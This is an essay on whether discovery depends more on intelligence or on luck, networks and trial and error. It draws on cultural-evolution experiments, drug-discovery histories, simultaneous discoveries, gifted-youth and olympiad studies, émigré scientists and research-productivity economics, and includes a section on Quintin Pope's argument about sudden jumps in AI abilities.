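In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment on luck in toolmaking. They asked French university students to make a wheel roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set in 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible wheels. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin. Weights set off-center, toward the top and front, give it a better start but make it harder to spin, so the fastest wheel has to balance the two effects.

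The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and then passed the last two wheels, with their speeds, to the next student in the chain. The average speed of a student's last wheel rose from 123.6 meters per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The best possible speed was about 154. After their tries, the students also predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The average score was 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

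In another 14 chains, students also wrote down a theory for their successor, which made no noticeable difference to speed. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six received one that covered both the spin and the start. Those whose theory covered only one of these factors mostly built wheels to suit it, and came to understand that factor better and the other worse. A bad model can therefore misdirect a goal-directed search, although here the gain and the loss in understanding canceled out.

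Other researchers doubt that the students learned so little. A team in Lyon led by François Osiurak repeated the experiment. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that the original test let students answer "no difference", which was always wrong. Students who expected the three answers to be right equally often would have lost about a third of their marks. When longer tests left out this option, understanding rose along with speed. Even the original data allow for some learning, because the margin of error includes a rise of a quarter of a point per generation, or one point by the fifth.

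In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version with 90 people and graded their written theories from 0 to 4. The grades rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four generations, and people with better theories built faster wheels. Scores on the prediction test were unrelated to theory grades or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues concluded that comparing two finished wheels is a different skill from building one, so the test was a poor measure of what people had learned. Some of the rise in grades may have come from copying, since each person read the previous person's theory.

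The experiment is also weaker evidence for blind search than it looks. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the anthropologist Olivier Morin objects that "learners do not tinker at random", and points out that the students avoided changes that would have harmed both speed and acceleration. Derex and colleagues agree that the students' intuitions sped up the search. The experiment had no comparison group that changed the weights at random, and none that gave one person all 25 tries. So it shows that people can improve a simple device they understand poorly, but it doesn't show that blind variation would have done as well.

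Understanding matters more when conditions change, according to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*. The Royal Navy, for example, largely eliminated scurvy after 1795 by giving sailors lemon juice, without knowing why it worked. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Nobody had a theory that would have shown the switch was a mistake, and scurvy crippled a British Arctic expedition in 1875.

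### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that innovation comes from networks of people more than from a talented few. They trace it to lucky accidents, new combinations of existing ideas, and small improvements. They say all three become more common when people meet more often, copy each other more accurately and differ more in what they know. In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna says it is better for an innovator to be social than smart.

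Henrich illustrated the idea in a 2015 book with two imaginary tribes, the Geniuses and the Butterflies. Each Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of working out an invention alone, but has only one friend to learn from. Each Butterfly has a 1 in 1,000 chance but has ten friends. Each friend who has the invention passes it on half the time. If *p* is the share of Geniuses who end up with the invention, then *p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × *p*/2, so *p* is about 18 percent. The same reasoning gives 99.9 percent for the Butterflies.

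This model measures how widely an invention spreads, not how soon somebody first makes it. The Geniuses are far better at discovery itself, since in tribes of 1,000 people, about 100 Geniuses would work out the invention alone, compared with one Butterfly.

The Butterflies can invent more often than the Geniuses when inventions build on one another. Suppose a new invention requires knowing three earlier ones that spread independently. Only 0.6 percent of Geniuses know all three, while nearly every Butterfly does, so the Butterflies make the new invention about 1.7 times as often. If it required only two earlier inventions, the Geniuses would still make it more than three times as often as the Butterflies.

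But intelligence remains useful in both tribes. If the Butterflies became ten times as inventive and kept all their friends, they would invent things ten times as often. Henrich's example shows that a large advantage in connections can outweigh a large advantage in ability. It does not show that returns to intelligence are low when connections stay the same, and those returns may even be highest in a well-connected society.

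There is some evidence that the number of people and the connections between them matter. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the traditional fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. In experiments, according to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, improvements accumulate more readily in larger or partly connected groups, and when people can teach or talk.

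The island figures also suggest that adding people brings diminishing returns. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about 5.5 times as many kinds of tool. At that rate, doubling the population adds about 24 percent more kinds of tool. This estimate is rough because the data cover only ten societies, and the Trobriand Islands, with about 8,000 people, had just 19 kinds.

*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* goes further than the 2016 paper and claims that large leaps rarely come from reasoning about causes. On this view, innovations don't depend on particular innovators, just as thoughts don't depend on particular neurons. *Not by transmission alone* points out that researchers on cultural evolution have mostly studied how ideas spread and survive, and have studied less how people come up with them. That makes it hard to say how much of the variation in ideas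 is blind.

### Pope's argument about human evolution

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope applied a similar idea to AI. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in AI abilities that some researchers expect, partly because humans advanced so suddenly compared with other animals. Pope thinks the human jump had a special cause: people pass on some of what they learn, whereas most of what other animals learn dies with them.

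Pope estimates that a brain makes at least two small adjustments per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Evolution adjusts the genes once in that time. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned survived in its culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Human abilities could then have risen quickly without any sudden improvement in the brain. Pope concludes that AI developers should not expect the same kind of jump, because they keep more than a tiny fraction of what their systems learn.

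The factor of 100,000 assumes that one adjustment in a brain is worth as much as one generation of natural selection. Nobody has shown this, and in MacKay's model a sexually reproducing species can gain hundreds of bits of useful information in one generation. One critic replied that many animals learn from their parents by imitation, so something else must have set humans apart. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected that explaining one jump would not make evolution irrelevant to every forecast about AI.

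Pope is probably right that accumulated knowledge explains most of the difference between people today and people 100,000 years ago, since their brains were about the same size. But using that knowledge seems to require a certain level of intelligence. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, surrounded by human culture, learned some signs and skills but never came close to a human child's progress.

### Chance and screening in medicine

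Drug discovery has better records than toolmaking. Chemists can start with a target, usually a protein they believe causes the disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. Or they can use phenotypic screening, which means testing many molecules on cells or animals and keeping those that improve the symptoms, even if nobody knows why they work. Screening is closer to evolutionary discovery, although people still choose the goal and the test.

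In 2011 David Swinney and Jason Anthony traced the origins of the 259 drugs that US regulators approved from 1999 to 2008. Of these, 75 worked in a new way, and 50 of the 75 were small molecules rather than large biological ones such as antibodies. Phenotypic screening had produced 28 of the 50, and target-based research 17. Among the 164 drugs that followed an existing approach, target-based research had produced 83 and phenotypic screening 30. Target-based research therefore did better when an approach already existed, which fits Kruel's view that intelligence is more useful for improving things than for finding new ones.

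Jörg Eder, Richard Sedrani and Christian Wiesmann of the drug company Novartis reached a different result in 2014. They counted 113 new kinds of drug from 1999 to 2013 and credited 78, including 33 biological drugs, to target-based research. They credited only eight of the 33 drugs found without a target to phenotypic screening. The other 25 came from chemists who started with a substance whose effects they already knew. These chemists had some guidance, so it would be misleading to count their drugs as products of blind search.

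Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents and found that target-based tests had produced only 9.4 percent of all approved small-molecule drugs. Sadri adds that even these drugs often work partly by affecting molecules other than their targets. But the total includes drugs from long before chemists could isolate most targets. Eder and colleagues date the necessary technology to about 1985, and a drug typically took another 20 years or more to go from first idea to approval.

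None of these studies counted the failures. If companies ran ten target-based projects for every phenotypic screen, then 28 successes from screens and 17 from target-based projects would make each screen about 16 times as likely to succeed. If they ran equal numbers, a screen would be less than twice as likely to succeed. Swinney and Anthony note that companies were concentrating on targets at the time, which would suggest a higher success rate for screens, but the long delay means that many of the drugs date from before that shift. We therefore can't tell from the counts which method discovers drugs at lower cost.

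Discoveries made purely by accident are rarer than those made by screening. In 2012 Emily Hargrave-Thomas, Bo Yu and Jóhannes Reynisson reviewed the history of 1,437 marketed drugs and found that luck in the laboratory or the clinic had played a part in discovering 84 of them, or 5.8 percent. One was sildenafil, which Pfizer was testing as a heart drug when men in a trial reported erections as an unexpected side effect. The company later sold it as Viagra. Chemists deliberately developed another 263 drugs as chemical relatives of the 84, about three for each lucky find, which brings the total to 24 percent.

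### A better test or more trials

Whether chemists start from a target or from symptoms, they rely on a test that imperfectly predicts how a molecule will affect patients. Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley argued in 2016 that improving the test matters far more than most drug companies assume. They calculated that raising the correlation between test results and benefit to patients by 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules.

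A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose that test results and true benefits both follow a bell curve, and the chemist picks the molecule with the highest test result. On average, its true benefit is its test result multiplied by the correlation between test results and true benefits. The table gives this benefit in standard deviations above the average molecule.

| Correlation | 1,000 molecules | 10,000 molecules | 100,000 molecules |
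|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |
| 0.7 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 3.07 |

Raising a test's correlation with the outcome it predicts from 0.5 to 0.6 helps slightly more than testing ten times as many molecules, and raising it to 0.7 helps more than testing a hundred times as many. Testing more molecules brings diminishing gains because the highest result rises very slowly as their number grows. Improving the test has a limit, since a correlation cannot exceed 1, but many real tests are probably far from that limit.

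A lucky observation gave scurvy researchers the test that made their search for vitamin C efficient. Rats make their own vitamin C, so researchers could not have produced scurvy in them by changing their diet. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich were studying a different disease, beriberi, when they unexpectedly found that guinea pigs get scurvy as people do. Researchers could then compare foods quickly, and they identified vitamin C 25 years later.

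### Simultaneous discovery

In many cases, two or more people have made the same discovery independently at about the same time, which we would not expect if the discovery depended on one exceptional mind. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases and asked whether inventions were inevitable. In 1961 Robert Merton reported on 264 cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three.

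Merton argued that discoveries made by one person would often have been made by others too, except that people stop working on a problem once someone publishes the answer. This is good evidence for Kruel's remark that Einstein was born at the right time. Lorentz and Poincaré had worked out much of the mathematics of special relativity by 1905. It is harder to name anyone who was close to general relativity before Einstein began working on it.

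Lists of simultaneous discoveries can't show how common such discoveries are, because the compilers looked only for cases with more than one discoverer. The psychologist Dean Simonton argued in 1979 that chance could produce the pattern in these lists. If the number of independent discoverers per possible discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, unrelated events, then Merton's ratio of 51 triples to 179 doubles implies an average of about 0.85 discoverers per possible discovery. Nobody would then have made 43 percent of the possible discoveries in the period, and about 63 percent of those that were made would have had only one discoverer. Long lists of simultaneous discoveries are therefore compatible with most discoveries having one discoverer.

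Some discoveries also come well ahead of their time. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed until other botanists reached similar results in 1900. Genetics would probably have developed at about the same time without him, but his work shows that someone could find these laws 34 years earlier with pea plants and simple arithmetic.

Merton still thought genius mattered. He found that Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that about 30 other people also made between them. Merton argued that a genius makes many discoveries that would otherwise take many different scientists, so the world could have done without Kelvin only if it had many other able people. Whether abler researchers discover more is a separate question, which requires data about individuals.

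Simultaneous discoveries show that existing knowledge limits what anyone can find, but this knowledge consists of earlier discoveries. A smarter scientist who shortened only the last step, which somebody else was about to take anyway, might save a few months. If smarter scientists halved the time for each of 20 successive discoveries, the whole series would take half as long. Bottlenecks such as waiting for better instruments would reduce the gain.

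### Recognizing luck and guiding trials

Louis Pasteur said in 1854 that chance favors only the prepared mind, and penicillin is the standard example. Its discovery began with luck, when Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a stray mold had killed bacteria on one of his plates, but turning it into a medicine took planned work. Others had seen molds kill bacteria in the 19th century, and Fleming failed to turn the substance into a usable drug. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took it up a decade later, after deliberately searching the literature on natural substances that kill bacteria. Their team purified it and tested it on infected mice in 1940, then on patients.

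However, a prepared mind isn't necessarily a more intelligent one. *Animal and human innovation* notes that Muthukrishna and Henrich also stress prepared minds, by which they mean a wide range of experience. Fleming had spent years looking for substances that kill bacteria, and a cleverer person without that background might have thrown the plate away. His example shows that a lucky discovery can require knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about the returns to intelligence.

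Defenders of deliberate research also point out that technology advanced much faster once scientific theory began to guide trials. The timing is some evidence that theory helped, but it isn't conclusive, because the number of researchers and their funding also grew over the same period.

In the early 1900s, Fritz Haber wanted to make ammonia, the basis of artificial fertilizer, from nitrogen and hydrogen. He used thermodynamics to calculate how much ammonia the gases could yield at any temperature and pressure. The calculations showed that he needed very high pressure and a catalyst that worked at moderate heat. Chemists could not identify that catalyst from theory, so by 1912 those at BASF had run about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 candidates. If they had also had to try each candidate at ten temperatures and ten pressures, they would have needed 250,000 tests.

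## Whether abler researchers discover more

Merton judged Lord Kelvin a genius by his discoveries, so Kelvin's record cannot show that ability leads to discovery. Testing whether it does requires measuring ability before the discoveries happen. Psychologists and economists have done this by comparing young people's test scores with what they had achieved years or decades later. Economists have also studied universities and countries that suddenly gained or lost scientists for political reasons.

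### Following talented children

In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which has followed more than 5,000 people. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) explains that most participants first scored in the top 3 percent on an ordinary school test and then, at about 12 or 13, took the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for students four or five years older. School tests are too easy to tell such children apart, but their SAT scores spread out as widely as those of high school students.

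The table shows the degrees that men in three cohorts had earned by age 33. It leaves out women because the ablest cohort had only 24. "Technical" means mathematics, computing, engineering or the physical sciences.

| Cohort | Average math SAT score | Any doctorate | Technical bachelor's degree | Technical doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 537 | 26% | 47% | 6% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 567 | 31% | 66% | 13% |
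| Top 1 in 10,000 | 729 | 50% | 82% | 28% |

About 1 percent of people in the United States earn a doctorate, even counting law and medicine. Men in the ablest cohort were five times as likely as men in the first cohort to earn a technical doctorate. Part of this gap comes from their choice of subject, since they were 1.8 times as likely to take a technical first degree. The remaining factor of about 2.8 comes from the larger share who went on from that degree to a doctorate.

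The cohorts took the test up to a decade apart, so comparing people within a cohort is safer. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 percent, into quarters by their SAT scores at 13. More than 25 years later, 13.2 percent of the top quarter held a patent, compared with 4.8 percent of the bottom quarter and about 1 percent of American adults. The top quarter also had more doctorates and scientific publications.

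*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* tested whether high scores matter only because they help people get into good graduate schools, which then make them productive. The study grouped 1,586 participants by highest degree. Among those with bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees alike, the share with a patent or a scientific paper rose with the childhood score. Lubinski and Benbow report similar results after controlling for the quality of the university.

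The gains also seem to flatten. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) found that 4.1 percent of 1,650 people in the top 1 percent had tenure at a major research university about four decades after the test. The figure was 7.5 percent among 320 SMPY members in the top 1 in 10,000, and 4.3 percent in a similar group of 259 from a Duke University program. The tenure rate was therefore less than twice as high in groups whose ability was a hundred times rarer. But these groups were about a decade younger at follow-up, which must have lowered their figures.

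The two groups in the top 1 in 10,000 also differed from each other. In the Duke group, 39 percent had published a peer-reviewed paper and 9 percent held a patent, compared with 24 and 15 percent in the SMPY group. With standard errors of 3 points or less, the difference in publications is too large to be chance. People chosen by the same cutoff can evidently differ a good deal in what they produce, for reasons other than their scores.

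### The threshold hypothesis

According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence helps creative work only up to some level, often put at an IQ of about 120. Seventy-nine scientists and university administrators wrote in *Science* in 2005 that there was little evidence that people who score at the very top on standardized tests have more successful scientific careers. Results from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) contradict this, at least for patents, papers and doctorates.

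Earlier studies could easily have missed the difference because they were too small. If the true patent rates in the top and bottom quarters of the top 1 percent are 13.2 and 4.8 percent, a study needs about 180 people in each quarter to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. That means about 720 people in the top 1 percent, which would require a random sample of about 72,000 people from the general public.

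Wai and Brown's (2021) review, *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, found little support for a threshold above which higher intelligence no longer predicts creativity. The studies that reported a threshold placed it at different levels, and several had small samples. Several larger studies found none, and even J. P. Guilford, the psychologist who popularized the idea, could not find one in his own data. Many of these studies used short creativity tests, which ask for things like unusual uses for a household object, so they are only indirect evidence about discovery.

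Intelligence can be a weak predictor of achievement even if the threshold hypothesis is wrong. Wai and Brown cite an analysis in which the correlation between intelligence and creative achievement in science was 0.19. At that correlation, people two standard deviations above average in intelligence would on average be only 0.38 standard deviations above average in achievement. The correlation probably understates the relationship, because the analysis excluded gifted samples and most of its studies relied on self-reported achievements. Still, 87 percent of SMPY's top quarter had no patent.

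### The two laureates Terman missed

In the 1920s Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, chose about 1,500 California children with very high IQs and followed them for the rest of his life. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who took Terman's test as children and scored too low to be included, both later won the prize in physics. People often cite this as proof that IQ has little to do with great science.

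The fact that a study of gifted children missed two future Nobel laureates is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose children in the top 1 percent of intelligence were 20 times as likely as other children to win a Nobel Prize. The other 99 percent would still produce 83 percent of the laureates, because they are so much more numerous. A study of exactly the top 1 percent would miss both of two future laureates 69 percent of the time. Even if the top 1 percent were 100 times as likely to win, the study would miss both a quarter of the time.

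The test was also poorly suited to finding physicists. Lubinski and Benbow describe it as highly verbal and say that a test of mathematical reasoning would undoubtedly have found both men, although nobody can check that now. One SMPY member, Terence Tao, took the math SAT well before his teens and won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, at 31. But Lubinski and Benbow acknowledge that modern talent searches, which test only mathematical and verbal reasoning, still miss about half of the children in the top 1 percent for spatial ability.

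Spatial ability helps predict what kind of work people produce. Among 563 SMPY members who took spatial tests, 160 had a patent or a refereed publication by age 48. Their math and verbal scores explained 10.5 percent of the variation in which of four kinds of work they produced, and adding spatial scores raised this to 18 percent. Any study that ranks people on a single test will therefore leave out abilities that matter for discovery.

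Terman's study had other flaws. The Templeton Foundation's *Gifts that keep on giving* notes that he included few poor children and almost no non-white ones, and that he wrote letters of recommendation for many of his subjects. The letters may have made those subjects more successful than their ability alone would have.

### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

SMPY compares talented people who went into many different careers. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) looks at a single field and follows all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad from 1981 to 2000. Contestants are high school students who attempt six problems worth 42 points in total. The average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11.

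Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants from the same country and the same year's olympiad. They found that each extra point was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics papers and 4.3 percent more citations, so a difference of 11 points was associated with about a third more papers and 60 percent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

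The table applies their estimates to three other outcomes, including invitations to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a mark of distinction.

| Outcome | Share of all contestants | Share with 11 more points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 33% | 1.5 |
| Speaker at the Congress | 1% | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.53% | 2.7 |

The advantage grows as the achievement gets rarer. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that talent may matter even more for exceptional research than for routine research, but a constant return to ability fits the table about as well as an increasing one. Suppose mathematical achievement follows a bell curve, and 11 more points shift a person's expected position on it by 0.3 standard deviations. The share of people above a given level of achievement would then rise from 22 percent to about 32 percent, and the share above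 a much higher level would rise from 0.2 percent to about 0.5 percent. The table's last row is also imprecise, because only about nine contestants had won a Fields Medal.

Opportunity matters too. Contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34 percent fewer papers and receive 56 percent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. By Agarwal and Gaule's estimates, this is equivalent to scoring 13 points lower out of 42. Worse universities and tighter finances could explain the gap, and so could harder training for the contest, if it raised some contestants' scores above their real ability.

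A high score may also help people succeed, rather than only reveal their talent. Agarwal and Gaule point out that it could boost their confidence or help them get into a better school, but they could not test for this effect directly.

Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, extended the comparison to five science olympiads and to winners of any of 126 major science prizes from 2010 to 2023. About one in 56 gold medalists at the mathematics olympiad had won such a prize, compared with about one in 150 silver medalists. The figure was one in 862 for graduates of Caltech, the most successful of ten leading universities. The comparison with Caltech somewhat overstates the olympiad medalists' advantage, since many graduates never meant to do research. The gap between gold and silver is more convincing because all the medalists were good enough at mathematics to reach the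 same contest.

The results were much weaker in other subjects. Medalists in the chemistry olympiad had won one prize and those in biology none. The biology contest began only in 1990, so many of its medalists have not had time to win major prizes. Solving set problems quickly may also have less to do with discovery in a field where people have to run experiments.

In December 2025 Arne Güllich and colleagues published a review in *Science* of research on nearly 35,000 elite performers in science, music, chess and sport. They concluded that exceptional young performers and world-class adults are mostly different people. Similarly, in the olympiad data, about 87 percent of the mathematics prizes went to people who had never competed at the olympiad. This is consistent with Agarwal and Gaule's findings, because a small group can have by far the best chances and still produce only a minority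 of the winners, as with Terman's laureates.

### Test scores and invention in Finland

Studies of gifted children and olympiad contestants are weak evidence about everyone else. In Finland, most young men take an intelligence test when they enter military service. *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016) matched these results with records of patents, education and family income. According to Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, the Finnish data show that being in the top tenth for IQ raises the chance of becoming an inventor by 2 to 3 percentage points, when the average chance is 1 percent. If that increase is relative to the other 90 percent, the top tenth supplies roughly a third of all inventors.

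The share of the explained variation in who becomes an inventor that is credited to IQ depends on what else the model includes. In their 2016 draft, Aghion and colleagues attributed 81.7 percent to a person's own education and 16.8 percent to IQ. In the 2017 version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017), IQ accounted for 66 percent and parents' education for 16 percent.

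These figures conflict less than they appear to. Clever teenagers are more likely to get engineering degrees, which lead to jobs where people file patents. Including the degree in a model therefore attributes some of ability's effect to education, while leaving it out attributes some of education's effect to ability. Both sets of percentages are also shares of only the variation that the model explains, and most of what determines who becomes an inventor may lie outside it.

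*The social origins and IQ of inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) shows that a man's chance of becoming an inventor rises with his father's income in Finland, as it does in the United States, even though Finnish education is free through university. IQ scores in Finland predict who becomes an inventor much better than they predict who becomes a doctor or a lawyer. Parents' education is the best predictor of who enters those two professions.

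### When places gain or lose scientists

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. About a decade later, Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. In a 2016 study, the economist Fabian Waldinger used both events to compare the value of scientists with that of facilities in physics, chemistry and mathematics departments.

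When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its output fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, four times as much as when it lost 10 percent of its facilities to bombing. Departments recovered from the bombing, but those that had lost scientists were still behind almost 50 years later. This suggests that a government can rebuild laboratories more easily than it can replace scientists.

The dismissals reduced both the number of scientists and their average ability, so Waldinger's main estimate doesn't isolate returns to ability. A better clue is that losing the most eminent scientists did the most harm, because they had attracted other good scientists to the department. Their influence on existing colleagues seems to have been smaller, since Waldinger found in an earlier study that those who stayed did not become less productive after the dismissals.

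Many of the dismissed scientists went to the United States. In 2014 Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger compared patenting by American inventors in the fields of chemists who had emigrated there with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. Most of the increase came from people new to those fields, while inventors already working in them did not become more productive. If some newcomers would otherwise have patented in other fields, American invention as a whole gained less than 31 percent.

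In a 2012 study, George Borjas and Kirk Doran found almost the opposite in mathematics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, several hundred Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States. They were strong in some areas, such as partial differential equations, and had done little in others, so Borjas and Doran could compare American mathematicians who faced many new competitors with those who faced few. Americans whose work overlapped most with the Soviets' published less, wrote fewer highly cited papers, and were more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the loss, but total output showed no sign of a large increase.

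The number of university posts probably limited total output. If ability had been the only scarce input, a few hundred excellent mathematicians should have added their work to everyone else's. Suppose a country has 100 posts and each mathematician writes one paper a year. Ten newcomers then arrive, each writing 1.5 papers a year. If the country creates ten new posts for them, output rises from 100 papers to 115. If they instead take ten existing posts, and the people they displace stop publishing, output rises only to 105.

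Attention can be just as scarce, since leading journals print a limited number of papers and a mathematician has time to read only some of them. Borjas and Doran counted papers and citations, so more good theorems might have raised the standard for publication without raising the count. Patent offices do not limit how many patents they grant, which may partly explain why the émigré chemists seem to have added more.

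In 2019 Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found similar evidence in the life sciences. They studied the fields of 452 eminent scientists who had died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' former collaborators published much less in those fields, but outsiders published about 8 percent more, and their new papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. An eminent scientist can therefore contribute a great deal to a field while still keeping other people's ideas out of it.

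These results complicate proposals to develop more talent. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that olympiad contestants as a group would publish 10 percent more papers if those from poorer countries were as productive as equally talented contestants from rich ones. They acknowledge that the extra mathematicians might displace others if posts are limited, as they were in the Soviet case. Creating more posts would remove that limit, but readers' time would still be limited.

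### Motivation, opportunity and credit

Nobody can assign intelligence to people at random, so all studies of individuals leave room for other explanations. Children who are good at mathematics often enjoy it and may spend far more time on it. If a high-scoring scientist works 60 hours a week and a lower-scoring one works 40, the first has 50 percent more time for research, whatever their abilities. Lubinski and Benbow themselves stress that extraordinary scientific work takes extraordinary commitment. Training also affects scores. In a randomized trial, students offered an advanced course scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on its final exam, and those who later reached the mathematics olympiad did better on one type of problem.

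Opportunity differs even more widely. Agarwal and Gaule cite American research in which children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely to become inventors as those born in Alabama. Differences in ability may explain some of these gaps, but a comparison of test scores that ignores family and place will overstate the effect of ability.

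The range of human ability is also narrow. Lubinski and Benbow point out that IQs in the top 1 percent run from about 137 to over 200, more than a third of the whole range. But if scores follow a bell curve, about nine in ten of these people score below 150. Diminishing and bounded returns are hard to tell apart over such a short range, and no study of people can show what a mind far outside the human range would discover.

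Prizes create a different problem because they reward rank. The International Mathematical Union awards at most four Fields Medals every four years, and it would award no more if every mathematician became ten times as productive. Being first matters in ordinary research too, since two people often work on the same discovery at once. Suppose one mathematician takes 50 weeks on average to prove a theorem and a rival takes 52, and each one's time varies by about a week either way. The faster one will finish first and get the credit 92 percent of the time, but the world will have each proof only about two weeks sooner than if the rival had worked alone.

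## Research productivity over time, in the economy and in AI

Economists have asked whether the same amount of research still brings as much progress as it used to. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published the best-known study of this question, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that research productivity, or progress per unit of research effort, had fallen in most of the fields they studied.

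Bloom and colleagues measured progress as a percentage growth rate, for example in crop yields. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers. This gives an "effective number of researchers", which rises when a company buys more equipment or hires more people.

### The example of Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues found that this rate held fairly steady from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18. This is a fall of 6.8 percent a year, which halves research productivity about every ten years.

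Across the United States economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed by nearly half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year.

The result depends heavily on measuring growth in percentages. At 35 percent a year, the number of transistors on a chip grows about three-million-fold over 43 years, so far more transistors were added in the last year than in the first. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity rose about 160,000-fold. Percentages suit economists because living standards grow in proportion, but a fall in productivity measured this way does not mean that each researcher achieves less in absolute terms.

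### The idea production function

Economists describe the same pattern with an idea production function:

new ideas per year = *θ* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

Here *A* is the existing stock of ideas, which for chips we can measure by the number of transistors. *S* is the effective number of researchers, and *θ* is a constant.

The parameter *φ* describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, as calculus did for physicists, and negative if they make new ones harder because researchers have already found the easy ideas. If *φ* is 1, a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth forever. If it is below 1, the same growth takes more and more researchers, even when past discoveries help.

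Bloom and colleagues call the shortfall *β*, which equals 1 − *φ*. In the simplest case, *β* is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which ideas grow. Moore's law, the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, is a very mild one by this measure. For chips, *β* is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, so each doubling of density made the next percentage gain about 15 percent harder. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate *β* at 3.1, so each doubling of productivity made the next percentage gain more than eight times harder.

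The other parameter, *λ*, allows for duplicated effort, as when two laboratories race to the same result and the second adds little. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas if *λ* = 1, which means no duplication, but increases it by only 41 percent if *λ* = 0.5. With *λ* = 0.5, the 18-fold rise in chip researchers had the same effect as a 4.2-fold rise without duplication, and the problems became 4.2 times harder instead of 18. It is hard to separate duplication from harder problems using historical totals, because the number of researchers and the stock of ideas have grown together.

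### Whether ideas are the problem

In 2025 Teresa Fort and colleagues argued that growth, not ideas, has become harder to find. They followed the patents of American companies over 45 years and looked separately at how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. Patents per researcher rose, and the link between patents and growth stayed fairly stable, but the part of companies' growth unrelated to patenting fell.

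A company can file more patents by dividing its ideas more finely, but Fort and colleagues also found little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. Their result is a serious objection to using economic growth as a measure of discovery. It is less relevant to Moore's law, because a count of transistors measures the technology directly.

Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu suggest another explanation. As research employs a larger share of the workforce, it has to recruit people with less aptitude for it, so the average ability of researchers falls. Suppose a country multiplies its researchers by ten, and the newcomers are half as productive as the original ones. Its research effort rises only 5.5-fold, so a headcount would overstate how much harder the problems had become. Bloom and colleagues already account for part of this by measuring research effort through spending, since less able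 researchers tend to earn less. To the extent that Ekerdt and Wu are right, the fall in research productivity is evidence that ability matters.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

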